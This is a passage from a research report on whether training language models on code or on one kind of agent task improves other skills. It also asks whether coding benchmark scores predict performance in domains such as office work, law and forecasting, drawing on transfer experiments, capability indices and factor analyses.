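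Tuning on code gave a modest overall benefit on language tasks. Waheed and colleagues compared an untuned model with models tuned on text, on code, and on an equal mix of both. One of the two models tuned with code performed best on 64% of natural-language tasks, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Zhao and colleagues found further evidence that structure matters. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish code from ordinary web text, then used it to find maths documents that resembled code, with indentation and explicit steps. Replacing some of the other maths documents with these raised maths scores by a relative 17.6%. The selected documents were about five times as long as the usual ones, so extra detail may have helped too. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in LLMs* offers similar evidence. It traces models' answers to reasoning problems back to influential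 pretraining documents, and finds that these show how to reach a solution, for example with a formula or code.

### From exam questions to long jobs

Almost all of these tests end after one answer, while an agent's job can take many steps. Training on code may help agents call tools, which they typically do by writing a short, strictly formatted message full of brackets, quotation marks and labels. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that such messages come naturally to a model pretrained on 65% code because its training data contained billions of similar patterns, which are rare in prose. This explanation is reasonable, but Petty and colleagues found that code made almost no difference to whether their fine-tuned models balanced their brackets.

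Small improvements in reasoning could matter more to an agent than to a model taking an exam. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time. If training on code raised that accuracy to 99.3%, the agent would finish without a mistake 50% of the time. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent, but an agent that works for hours can often notice and fix them.

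Finished programs contain few examples of someone running a command, reading the error and trying something else. That may be why recordings of agents at work helped Nvidia's model more than additional code repositories did. A model could gain three points on science questions from training on code and still work on the wrong spreadsheet for an hour without correcting the mistake.

The experiments therefore give some reason to think that training on code improves reasoning at individual steps, but very little evidence about whether it helps an agent keep working toward its goal. The models tested were also much smaller than today's leading ones, which go through extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining. That later training could build on what a model learned from code or make it irrelevant.

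## Does reinforcement learning on one kind of agent task help with another?

Training on office tasks has made at least one model better at fixing software. In other experiments, models trained on a single kind of task got worse at the rest. Such experiments give the most direct evidence on whether training in one domain causes gains in another, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. Researchers often train models on software and test them on more software, but they rarely, if ever, test those models on office work. Transfer in that direction matters most for this report.

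### Office practice and software scores

Surge AI published the experiment with 363 office tasks in August 2026. It used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* describes a review of a company's software subscriptions as an example of the work. The agent has to find the contracts, extract the renewal dates, compare each tool's cost with how much people use it, and recommend which ones to cancel. It can easily make a mistake, such as cancelling a cheap, little-used tool that another system depends on.

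The Qwen model rarely completed such long tasks at first, so the team began by training it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs from another open model, Kimi K2.6. The team then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with an automatic check that gave partial credit.

*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* reports gains on five outside benchmarks, as well as on 40 office tasks that the team had held back from training:

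| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks | Office work like that in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long jobs using several tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping a customer while following company policy | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real programs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
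| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks, so the gain there amounts to about 42 tasks. The trained model solved 77 tasks that the original had failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split. The 2.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is much weaker evidence. A later version of that benchmark has 89 tasks, and a gain of that size would be only two or three of them.

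The model also worked differently on software after the office training. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%. Its changes added 112 lines of code on average, down from 416. It looked things up about as often as before, but 14.3% of what it read was material it had already seen, down from 22.5%.

The researchers also compared individual runs and found that the model's behavior changed in similar ways in office work and software after training. In one office task, the model had to reconcile a library's history books against records in several files. The original model read part of a spreadsheet, saved the 44 books it found, and checked only that saved file before treating it as the full catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the spreadsheet and confirmed that both had the same 347 authors. In a software task, the model had to restructure part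 of a web application. The original model checked that the new functions existed but left other parts of the program calling the old ones, while the trained model searched for those calls and updated them.

These examples make the result easier to believe, but the researchers chose them for clarity, and only from tasks that the trained model solved and the original failed. The about 35 tasks that only the original solved might show bad habits that the training introduced.

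The source of the good habits is also unclear. The team didn't test the imitation and reinforcement learning stages separately, so the model may have learned to check its work by copying Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 could have picked up that habit from its own training on code, in which case the gain on software tasks would have originated in software training and been passed on through spreadsheet tasks.

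The choice of teacher can matter. In *Terminal-Universe*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on about 36,000 existing recordings of agents working in a terminal, and another copy on a stronger model's fresh attempts at the same tasks. The first copy's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 47.0% to 36.7%, while the second copy's rose to 52.1%.

Some of Surge AI's office training tasks also resembled software work, because they involved a terminal where the model could practise shell commands. During reinforcement learning, a poor attempt could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 for effort, such as calling tools and finishing normally. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model persisting longer at tasks.

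The team trained one model once and didn't compare the result with an equal amount of training on software tasks, which might have raised the software scores far more. Further passes through the same 363 tasks didn't help and eventually made the model worse. Surge AI sells training data, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that a few hundred well-made tasks have wide benefits. The result would be much more convincing if a group without that interest replicated it.

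### From software outward

Researchers who train models on software tasks have mostly tested them on exam questions or on more software. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, February 2025) describes training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to repair bugs. The reward depended on how closely the model's change resembled a human programmer's. The model wrote a single answer to each problem and used no tools, so it wasn't learning to work as an agent.

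The model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose from 86.5% to 86.8%. Most of the maths gain came from better answer formatting. The original model often ignored the required answer format. When the researchers accepted a second common format, the original scored 70.9%, which leaves a gain of about 3 points.

For comparison, the team trained another copy by imitation, on worked solutions to similar problems mixed with general coding and conversation data. This copy did slightly worse than the original on MMLU and less than a point better on maths under the more lenient marking. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, Huan and colleagues found a similar difference when training on maths problems, with reinforcement learning transferring to other domains better than imitation on the same problems. A plausible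 reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens things a model can already do, while imitation shifts it towards the methods in the examples. But Huan and colleagues tested single answers, and the result might not hold for long tasks.

Mehta and colleagues, also at Surge AI, did train a model as an agent, using reinforcement learning alone on Kimi K2.7 Code, which already specialised in programming. Its gains ranged from 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 20 points on SWE-Marathon, which asks agents to build complete systems over several hours. The 20-point gain is less impressive than it sounds, because it means the model solved five of 20 tasks instead of one. The model also improved on both of the six benchmarks that used harnesses it had never seen in training, so it hadn't just learned the quirks of one harness.

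Some of the tasks involved science, hardware and media. In one, the model had to write a program that solved a two-dimensional physics equation, with no reference answers to check it against. The original model wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional and tested its program on data based on the same mistake. The trained model picked a solution, worked out which problem it would solve, and checked whether its program could recover that solution. This habit would also be useful in engineering or auditing, but all six benchmarks consist of coding or terminal work, so we can't tell from them whether the model would check a budget as carefully.

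At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, came closer to the question. They trained a model in eight stages, including one on general tool use followed by one on coding and terminal tasks. They tested it on five benchmarks before and after the coding stage:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 38.76% | 40.17% |
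| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real programs | 65.60% | 67.80% |
| LiveCodeBench | Short programming problems | 73.36% | 75.64% |
| AIME 26 | Competition maths | 87.60% | 87.40% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 96.16% | 95.68% |

The coding stage slightly improved all three programming scores and barely changed the other two. It was short, with about 4,000 tasks, and its gain on SWE-bench Verified had disappeared by the end of the eight stages. Small effects elsewhere would have been hard to detect.

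Chang and colleagues tested the model on general tool use just before the coding stage, but not immediately after it. On one of those tests, MCP-Atlas, the score rose from 42.8% before the coding stage to 45.3% for the finished model. This suggests that coding practice did no lasting harm to general tool use. It doesn't show that coding helped, because after the coding stage the model was also trained on web search and on the quality of open-ended answers before the final test.

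No 2026 study has turned up that trains a model only on agentic coding and then tests it on office, web or graphical tasks, but the tools to run one exist. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes a framework that trains agents separately on bug fixing, web research and general tool use. In the bug-fixing run, the success rate rose from about 11% to 43% in 60 steps. A researcher with three agents like these could test each one on the other two kinds of task.

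Scores for finished coding models are weak evidence of whether training on one kind of agent task helps with another. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports tests of one such model on web navigation and customer-service conversations. These scores reflect all of a model's training, and most finished coding models were trained on much more than code.

### When practice makes other skills worse

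Reinforcement learning on one task can also damage a model's skills at others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used four environments in which an agent reads descriptions and types actions. ALFWorld simulates household chores, WebShop online shopping, and SciWorld laboratory experiments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The researchers trained a model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others, repeating each experiment three times.

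This table gives success rates for a model that had first imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban:

| Further practice in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

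Reinforcement learning in the chosen environment raised the score there by 20 to 61 points and lowered every other score. Without the imitation stage, four of the six scores in other environments fell, and the other two, both on Sokoban, rose slightly. The imitation stage seems to have protected the three skills it covered but made Sokoban scores more likely to drop.

Models trained in SciWorld kept the most of their other skills, followed by those trained in Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues identified two properties of the environments that might explain this order. One is how much information the agent has to process at each step, which they measured by the length of the descriptions. These averaged 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three. The other is how much planning a task requires, which they measured by the average number of steps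 an agent took, counting each failure as 50 steps. WebShop averaged about 34 steps and the others 42 to 44.

SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures. Realism seemed to matter much less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, did less harm than training on realistic chores.

It is easy to find two properties that fit a ranking of only four environments, so Liu and colleagues tested one of them directly by adding irrelevant details to about half of the training attempts. An agent in a kitchen might read that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. They tried this in three environments with the model in the table, and its combined score outside the training environment rose by 6% to 33% in relative terms.

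This is decent evidence that richer descriptions help preserve other skills, perhaps because the agent has to learn which details matter. It is much weaker evidence for positive transfer, because eight of the nine scores were still lower than before reinforcement learning. Only the model trained on shopping with distractions improved, from 21.9% to 25.8% on household chores. The researchers didn't test planning in the same way, because changing how much planning a task needs would change the task itself.

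By these two measures, coding should be a fairly safe task to train on. A large program gives an agent plenty to read, and a single task can take more than a hundred steps.

Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, while Surge AI used a Qwen model with 122 billion, and larger models may lose less of their ability on other tasks. Surge AI's tasks also covered 27 categories of work, which probably made it harder for the model to settle into a single routine. Surge AI trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, partly because earlier research had found that this method causes less forgetting. Any of these differences could explain why Surge AI saw gains and Liu and colleagues saw losses.

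Even within software, training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at another. *HYBRID-GYM* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several datasets for training coding agents by imitation. Two bug-fixing datasets raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6% and 34.4%, but lowered its score on a test-writing benchmark from 9.0% to 2.8% and 4.4%. A third bug-fixing dataset slightly improved test writing. Training on one kind of software work can also help with others. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on work in code repositories, its average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 47.0% to 50.0%.

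A habit that is useful on one task sometimes hurts performance on another. *OpenVisTool* (2026) describes training a model on one kind of image task at a time. Training on graphical interfaces alone raised its score on finding details in pictures by 14.1 points. But a model that learns to zoom in repeatedly on small regions can do worse when it has to take in a whole page. An agent trained only on coding might likewise learn to trust any script that runs without errors, as Ivanov and colleagues suspected of the agent that ran their fictional company.

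### What carries over

When training on one kind of task helps with another, the model may have learned better habits of planning and checking. It may also have learned to use knowledge it already had, or become familiar with the formats that tools and tests require. The difference matters for forecasting because good habits could help in almost any job, while familiarity with formats would bring only a one-off gain.

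Learning the required format explains a surprising amount of the gain from training. The Llama model in the bug-repair experiment wrote its code changes in that format 12.2% of the time before training and 95.6% of the time afterwards.

Xie and colleagues tested the importance of format more directly. In one of their training tasks, the agent had to find a function from a description and insert a comment with a plan. When the researchers let the agent put the plan in a message instead of editing the file, most of the benefit for bug fixing disappeared. They also trained models to imitate recordings of OpenAI's o3-mini, which often reasoned in one turn and acted in the next, and these models learned to keep thinking and never call a tool. The researchers fixed this by joining each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it.

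But familiarity with tools isn't enough. Xie and colleagues put single-file programming puzzles into the same harness, with the same tools, and found that practice on them did little for bug fixing. Tasks that made the agent search a large program worked better, and longer recordings and examples from many programs also helped. Using the same programs that appear in the benchmark gave no extra benefit, so the agents were probably learning how to explore a program more than facts about particular ones. The full set of training tasks contained no bug fixing, yet training on them raised the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 32.4%.

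The Surge AI office experiment probably involved some of both. Its training tasks shared some tool code with Toolathlon, so familiarity could account for part of the gain on that benchmark. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the gain on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent has to understand and change an unfamiliar program. During training, though, the model sometimes repeated a badly formatted command until it had no room for more text, and a model that stopped doing this would improve at almost any long task.

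The office tasks taught the model nothing about the programs in SWE-Bench Pro, so it must have solved the additional tasks mostly with knowledge it already had. In one task, both the original model and the trained one found existing functions that did what the request required. The trained model used them, while the original rewrote the behaviour and got part of it wrong. Mehta and colleagues saw something similar in their coding experiment. On one benchmark, the original model's failed attempts passed a median of 86% of the tests for the new feature. It could evidently do most of the work but often missed a requirement or two.

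Better habits and better use of knowledge are hard to separate, because checking its work can lead a model to use knowledge it had ignored. Missing knowledge also limits how far such gains can spread. A careful agent will still get a tax return wrong if it hasn't learned the relevant rule and can't look it up.

The best evidence that habits transfer is that the office-trained model nearly doubled how often it ran software tests, even though its training didn't reward running them. Its scores also improved, but nobody has shown that the extra testing was the cause. If habits do transfer, practice with hidden tests should help office work more than practice with visible ones. An agent that can't see the tests has to decide for itself what would show that the job is done, as it usually must with a report or a budget.

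To separate these explanations, researchers could run a larger experiment, training one copy of a model on long office tasks, a second on short, easy tasks with the same tools, and a third on long coding tasks. If the first two improved equally at software tasks, familiarity with the tools would be enough to explain the gain. If only the first improved, planning and checking would be the more likely cause. The third copy's scores on office tasks would show whether training on coding helps with office work, a result that is still missing.

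## Do coding scores predict scores in other domains?

Published scores for finished models can't show whether coding practice makes a model better at office work, but coding scores could still help predict which models do it well. If the models that write the best code also write the best legal memos, a law firm could choose a model by its coding score without knowing why the two skills go together.

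### How well the rankings agree

The correlations mentioned earlier, 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category, are rank correlations. They measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models, from 1 for the same order through 0 for no relation to −1 for the reverse order. As a rough guide, the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about 75% of the time at a correlation of 0.68, and about 80% of the time at 0.79.

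Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other", and took the median correlation over pairs from different categories. The 0.68 is therefore typical of such pairs, not a figure for coding against law specifically. Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and it included pairs with as few as five models in common. If two benchmarks rank five models in the same order, except that the best model on one comes last on the other, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.

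The category labels may also fail to separate different abilities. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested ability. Rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on tests of the same ability. In some cases, rankings agreed more closely between tests that shared a format than between tests that shared a subject. Rankings on one test of social bias were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. The small gap between 0.68 and 0.79 could therefore mean that different abilities are closely linked, or that the labels don't separate different abilities. Desai and colleagues used only tests that end after one reply, so their results are weak evidence about agents.

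### One large dimension and one small one

Principal component analysis takes a table of all the scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns, called a component, that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If ten benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would capture about a tenth of the variation.

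When Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its capabilities index, the largest component explained about half of the variance. A model that scores high on this component tends to do well on most of the benchmarks, because the main weights are all positive and fairly similar. They range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research maths test to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23.

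The next component was much smaller, on the borderline of what random data would produce. It had positive weights on simulated office jobs, operating a computer desktop and a factory-building video game, and negative weights on video, visual prediction and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the "Claudiness" in the title of Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence that Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at maths. But none of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights is a standard coding test, and the component separates agentic tasks from exam-style tests more clearly than it separates coding from other domains.

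A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that in most generations, Claude models did better on software benchmarks, and worse on maths, than their general scores would predict. The gap in maths has nearly closed in two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7. That could be a delayed benefit of coding, or Anthropic may have put more resources into maths.

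The size of the general component depends heavily on which tests are included. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variation across five tests of knowledge, maths, science and writing short programs. Epoch AI's table also included vision, games and computer use. Krakauer compares the component with the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores, which typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation. Krakauer also notes that psychologists have argued for a century about whether that factor causes anything or only summarises the scores.

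### A single score for general capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this general component into a scale. Old benchmarks become too easy and new ones are too hard for old models, so few models have taken all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the solution, which is to link tests through the models they have in common. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

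$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the known scores, without using release dates. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

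Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML asks a model to solve unusual machine-learning problems by writing code, while ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 points on the coding test and 47 on the puzzles. Even if a single ability determined scores in every domain, a 20-point gain in coding wouldn't imply an equal gain in the others.

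The index can't test whether a single ability determines performance on all the benchmarks, because its formula assumes this. Its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, which gives the assumption some support, but less than it seems. Epoch AI notes that a high correlation is to be expected because the index is made from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI also publishes versions of its general index for software and maths alone. These help identify models that are unusually good at one or the other, but they can't show whether software is improving faster. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that both versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. If scores on software tests rise twice as fast as scores on maths tests, the general fit gives the software tests steeper slopes, which cancel the difference. Both versions therefore rise at the same overall pace as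 the general index.

A later extension describes each model by four abilities instead of one and lets each benchmark draw on them in different proportions. Judging by the benchmarks that define them, the abilities are abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. SWE-Bench Pro falls under agentic work, as does a benchmark of paid freelance projects. So in this version, long software tasks have more in common with freelance work than with science questions.

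The four axes are not well established. The table behind them had only 6% of its cells filled, and repeated runs produced different axes until the developers assumed that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption builds in some of the joint progress that a sceptic would want to test. The extension predicted missing scores far better than a single axis did, but it included people as well as models. Some of the improvement may come from distinguishing the two groups, since the puzzles are easy for people but not for models.

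### How release dates create a correlation

All these methods mostly compare old models with new ones. Suppose a benchmark company tests four models in each of three years, on coding and on legal work. These invented results give the coding score first and the legal score second:

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 | 35, 15 | 35, 25 |
| 2025 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 | 55, 35 | 55, 45 |
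| 2026 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 | 75, 55 | 75, 65 |

Coding scores do not predict legal scores within a single year, since the correlation within each year is exactly 0. In 2026, the two agents with the higher coding scores scored 55 and 65 on legal work, and so did the two with the lower coding scores.

Across all twelve models, it is 0.91. In a table as regular as this one, the correlation depends only on how much the yearly averages vary, $B$, and how much models vary within a year, $W$:

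$$r = \frac{B}{B + W} = \frac{266.7}{266.7 + 25} = 0.91$$

Adding older models raises $B$ but does not change $W$. The correlation would be 0.80 with 2025 and 2026 only, and 0.95 with another year of still weaker models at the start, although the newer models would be the same. Epoch AI warns of this in its own data, where one benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

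Newer models tend to score higher. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models.

A high correlation across models from many years is therefore weak evidence that coding and legal skill have a common source. One way to correct for this is to compare only models from about the same date. Another is to subtract from each score the score expected for a model of that date. In the invented table, subtracting the yearly averages leaves every model 5 points above or below average on each test, and the correlation falls to 0.

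Subtracting the averages removes everything that changed over time, which could include real shared progress. For example, each year's larger pretraining run could have improved both skills and produced the same table. A correlation of 0 after the correction therefore wouldn't prove that the skills are unrelated. A correlation that stays high is more informative, since dates can't explain it, but it may still have other causes. For example, a rich company may release models that are better at both skills than a poor company's models from the same month.

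### What remains after the correction

Correlations in real data shrink after the correction but stay well above zero. Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores on each of the five tests, using 19 models with complete scores. The general component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of tests stayed positive, averaging 0.71. The short programming test correlated most strongly with primary-school arithmetic problems, at 0.90.

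Krakauer also used four of the tests to analyse models from separate periods. The general component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, 80% among seven from mid-2024, and 64% among four released later. The decline could mean that models have become more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that it could also be chance, since the last group has only four models.

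*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) makes a similar correction for model size instead of date. Subtracting the score expected of a model with the same number of parameters lowered the average rank correlation between 19 kinds of reasoning exercise from 0.64 to 0.48. By the same rough guide as before, the model that did better on one exercise would then do better on another about two times in three.

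Neither of these analyses included agents, but *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did, using a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu used factor analysis, a method related to principal component analysis, to try to separate what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation before Zhu removed the time trend and 59.6% afterwards. This drop is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 5.

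After the correction, the benchmarks fell into groups. Each number in this table, called a loading, shows how strongly a benchmark goes with a factor once the other factors are taken into account:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Agentic factor | Knowledge factor | Physics factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GDPval | Professional work products | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
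| τ³-Banking | Banking tasks under company policy | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| SciCode | Writing code for scientific problems | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics problems | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Scores on command-line work correlate with those on professional work, while scores on writing scientific code correlate mostly with those on answering science questions. If this pattern is real, a terminal benchmark should predict performance on office work better than a benchmark of short scientific programs does, even though both test coding.

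The pattern is only suggestive, however. Zhu set a rule in advance for how many factors the data could support, and the rule allowed just one. The three factors are also closely related. On the one-factor reading, neither the work benchmarks nor Terminal-Bench measures anything separate from general ability.

Some benchmarks barely follow the general trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares older and newer models, giving each a generous computing budget. The newer model did better in roughly 93% of pairs on Terminal-Bench, but in only about 53% on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions. Chance would give 50%, so Terminal-Bench scores would have been a poor guide to these models' progress in health advice.

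### Predicting a score nobody has seen

A more direct test of prediction is to hide a benchmark and try to work out its scores from the others. Zhu did this for four work-related benchmarks, counting Terminal-Bench 2.1 as one of them, and measured how much of the variation in the hidden scores each method explained:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
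| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

A model's other scores predict a given score much better than its age and scale do. A plain average of those scores captures most of that information. Using three factors instead of the average gave slightly better predictions with the two simplest methods, which were also the most accurate, but worse predictions with two more flexible methods.

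Someone with only a coding score could not expect predictions this accurate. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time, so the prediction for GDPval could still use scores from the banking test and another customer-service test. Zhu notes that hiding all four work benchmarks together would have been a stricter test. The models with hidden scores also came from the same period as the models used to make the predictions, so the study did not test predictions for the next generation of models.

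Kearns came closer to a forecast by fitting predictions for each kind of reasoning exercise on the lower 80% of scores and then predicting the top 20%. Predictions based on abilities estimated from the other exercises had an average squared error of 1.16 on the top scores, compared with 3.56 for predictions based on model size alone. The ability-based predictions had a smaller error, 0.86, on the lower scores. Scores on some tasks therefore help predict how the strongest models will do on others, but less accurately than for the weaker models used to fit the predictions. All of the exercises were short reasoning problems, which are much more alike than programming and law.

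### A release with uneven gains

Another way to look for independence between coding and other skills is to find a release that improved at coding but not at something else. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be an example. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reported that the model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 62.0 for GLM-5.1. A short online post then reported that GLM-5.2 did no better than GLM-5.1 on FutureSim, a forecasting test, and presented this as an answer to the question of whether coding gains generalise.

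Goel, Chandak and colleagues, in *FutureSim*, replay the news from the first three months of 2026 one day at a time, to agents whose training ended before then. The agents can search articles up to the simulated date. They answer 330 questions by giving probabilities to several possible outcomes, and can revise them as news arrives. For each question, the score is

$$1 - \sum_{o} \left(p(o) - y_o\right)^2$$

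where $p(o)$ is the probability the agent gave to outcome $o$, and $y_o$ is 1 for the true outcome and 0 for the rest. The sum includes the true outcome even if the agent never listed it. In one sample forecast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave 34% to one candidate for prime minister of Nepal and between 5% and 18% to each of four others. That forecast earns 0.51 if the favourite wins and −0.17 if the winner is someone not on the list. Making no forecast earns 0, and complete confidence in a wrong answer earns −1.

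Forecasting requires an agent to judge how much it doesn't know. Most coding benchmarks don't measure this, because code that passes the tests gets full marks however unsure the agent was. Forecasting is therefore a sensible place to look for a skill that coding practice might not improve.

Still, the evidence from GLM-5.2 is thin. Goel and colleagues published results for GLM-5.1 but not GLM-5.2, so the comparison relies on the post. With 330 questions, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy would be six or seven questions, which chance variation could easily hide.

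Nor was GLM-5.2 an improvement in coding alone. CodingFleet, a company that sells coding tools, compiled Z.ai's own figures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Large changes to software | 18.0% | 46.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real programs | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert academic questions | 31.0% | 40.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 86.2% | 91.2% |
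| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 95.3% | 99.2% |

The model improved on science and maths too, so the FutureSim result can't isolate the effect of coding. If the result holds up, it shows that a model can improve on many popular tests without getting better at forecasting. Latent Space also reported that GLM-5.2 ranked about the same as its predecessor on Text Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, although it gained in some categories, including medicine. One possible reason is that developers prepare their models for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that the makers of open models do this more aggressively than other developers.

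The gains in software were also uneven. GLM-5.2 gained 28 points on DeepSWE and fewer than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) argues that a coding score reflects the particular skills its tasks require and shouldn't be treated as a measure of software engineering in general. If the gain on one coding benchmark doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain on another, it is unlikely to predict the gain in law.

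### What a user can learn from a coding score

A law firm can be fairly confident that a new model with an excellent coding score will beat a model from two years ago at legal work. It can be less confident when comparing two models released in the same month. If the correlation of 0.71 that Krakauer found after removing the time trend applied to coding and law, the model that was better at coding would also be better at legal work about three times in four. That assumption is generous, because Krakauer's tests were all exam-like and none involved legal practice. A score on long agentic tasks is probably a better guide than a score on short programs. The firm also has reason to be wary of a developer whose models have a record of doing unusually well at software.

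The coding score alone is almost no help in predicting how good the new model will be at legal work. A model can solve 80% of the tasks on a coding benchmark and 30% on a legal one, and both numbers depend on how hard the benchmarks' makers chose to make the tasks. To estimate the new model's legal score, the firm would need both coding and legal scores for several earlier models. Even then, the estimate would apply only to that legal benchmark, which may be very different from the firm's own work.

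Coding scores are least useful for predicting how much a new release will improve in another domain. The studies by Krakauer, Kearns and Zhu all correlate the scores that models have reached. To predict gains, someone would have to calculate how much each release improved on its predecessor and check whether the releases that gained most in coding also gained most in law. Those gains could be weakly correlated even when the scores are very highly correlated, for instance if some developers spent a year on coding alone. Until someone does that analysis, the firm would learn more by giving the old and new models the same few dozen past cases and having a lawyer compare the results without knowing which model wrote which.

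## How long are the tasks that agents can complete outside software?

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so researchers can't tell from raw scores whether a model is better at coding or at law. To compare domains, they usually measure tasks by how long people take to complete them. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which researchers estimate that the agent succeeds half the time.

METR found in 2025 that agents' time horizons were much shorter for visual computer use than for software, but were growing at a similar rate. Rough calculations suggest that this was still true in mid-2026. For much office work, however, longer tasks are barely harder for models than short ones, so a time horizon means very little.

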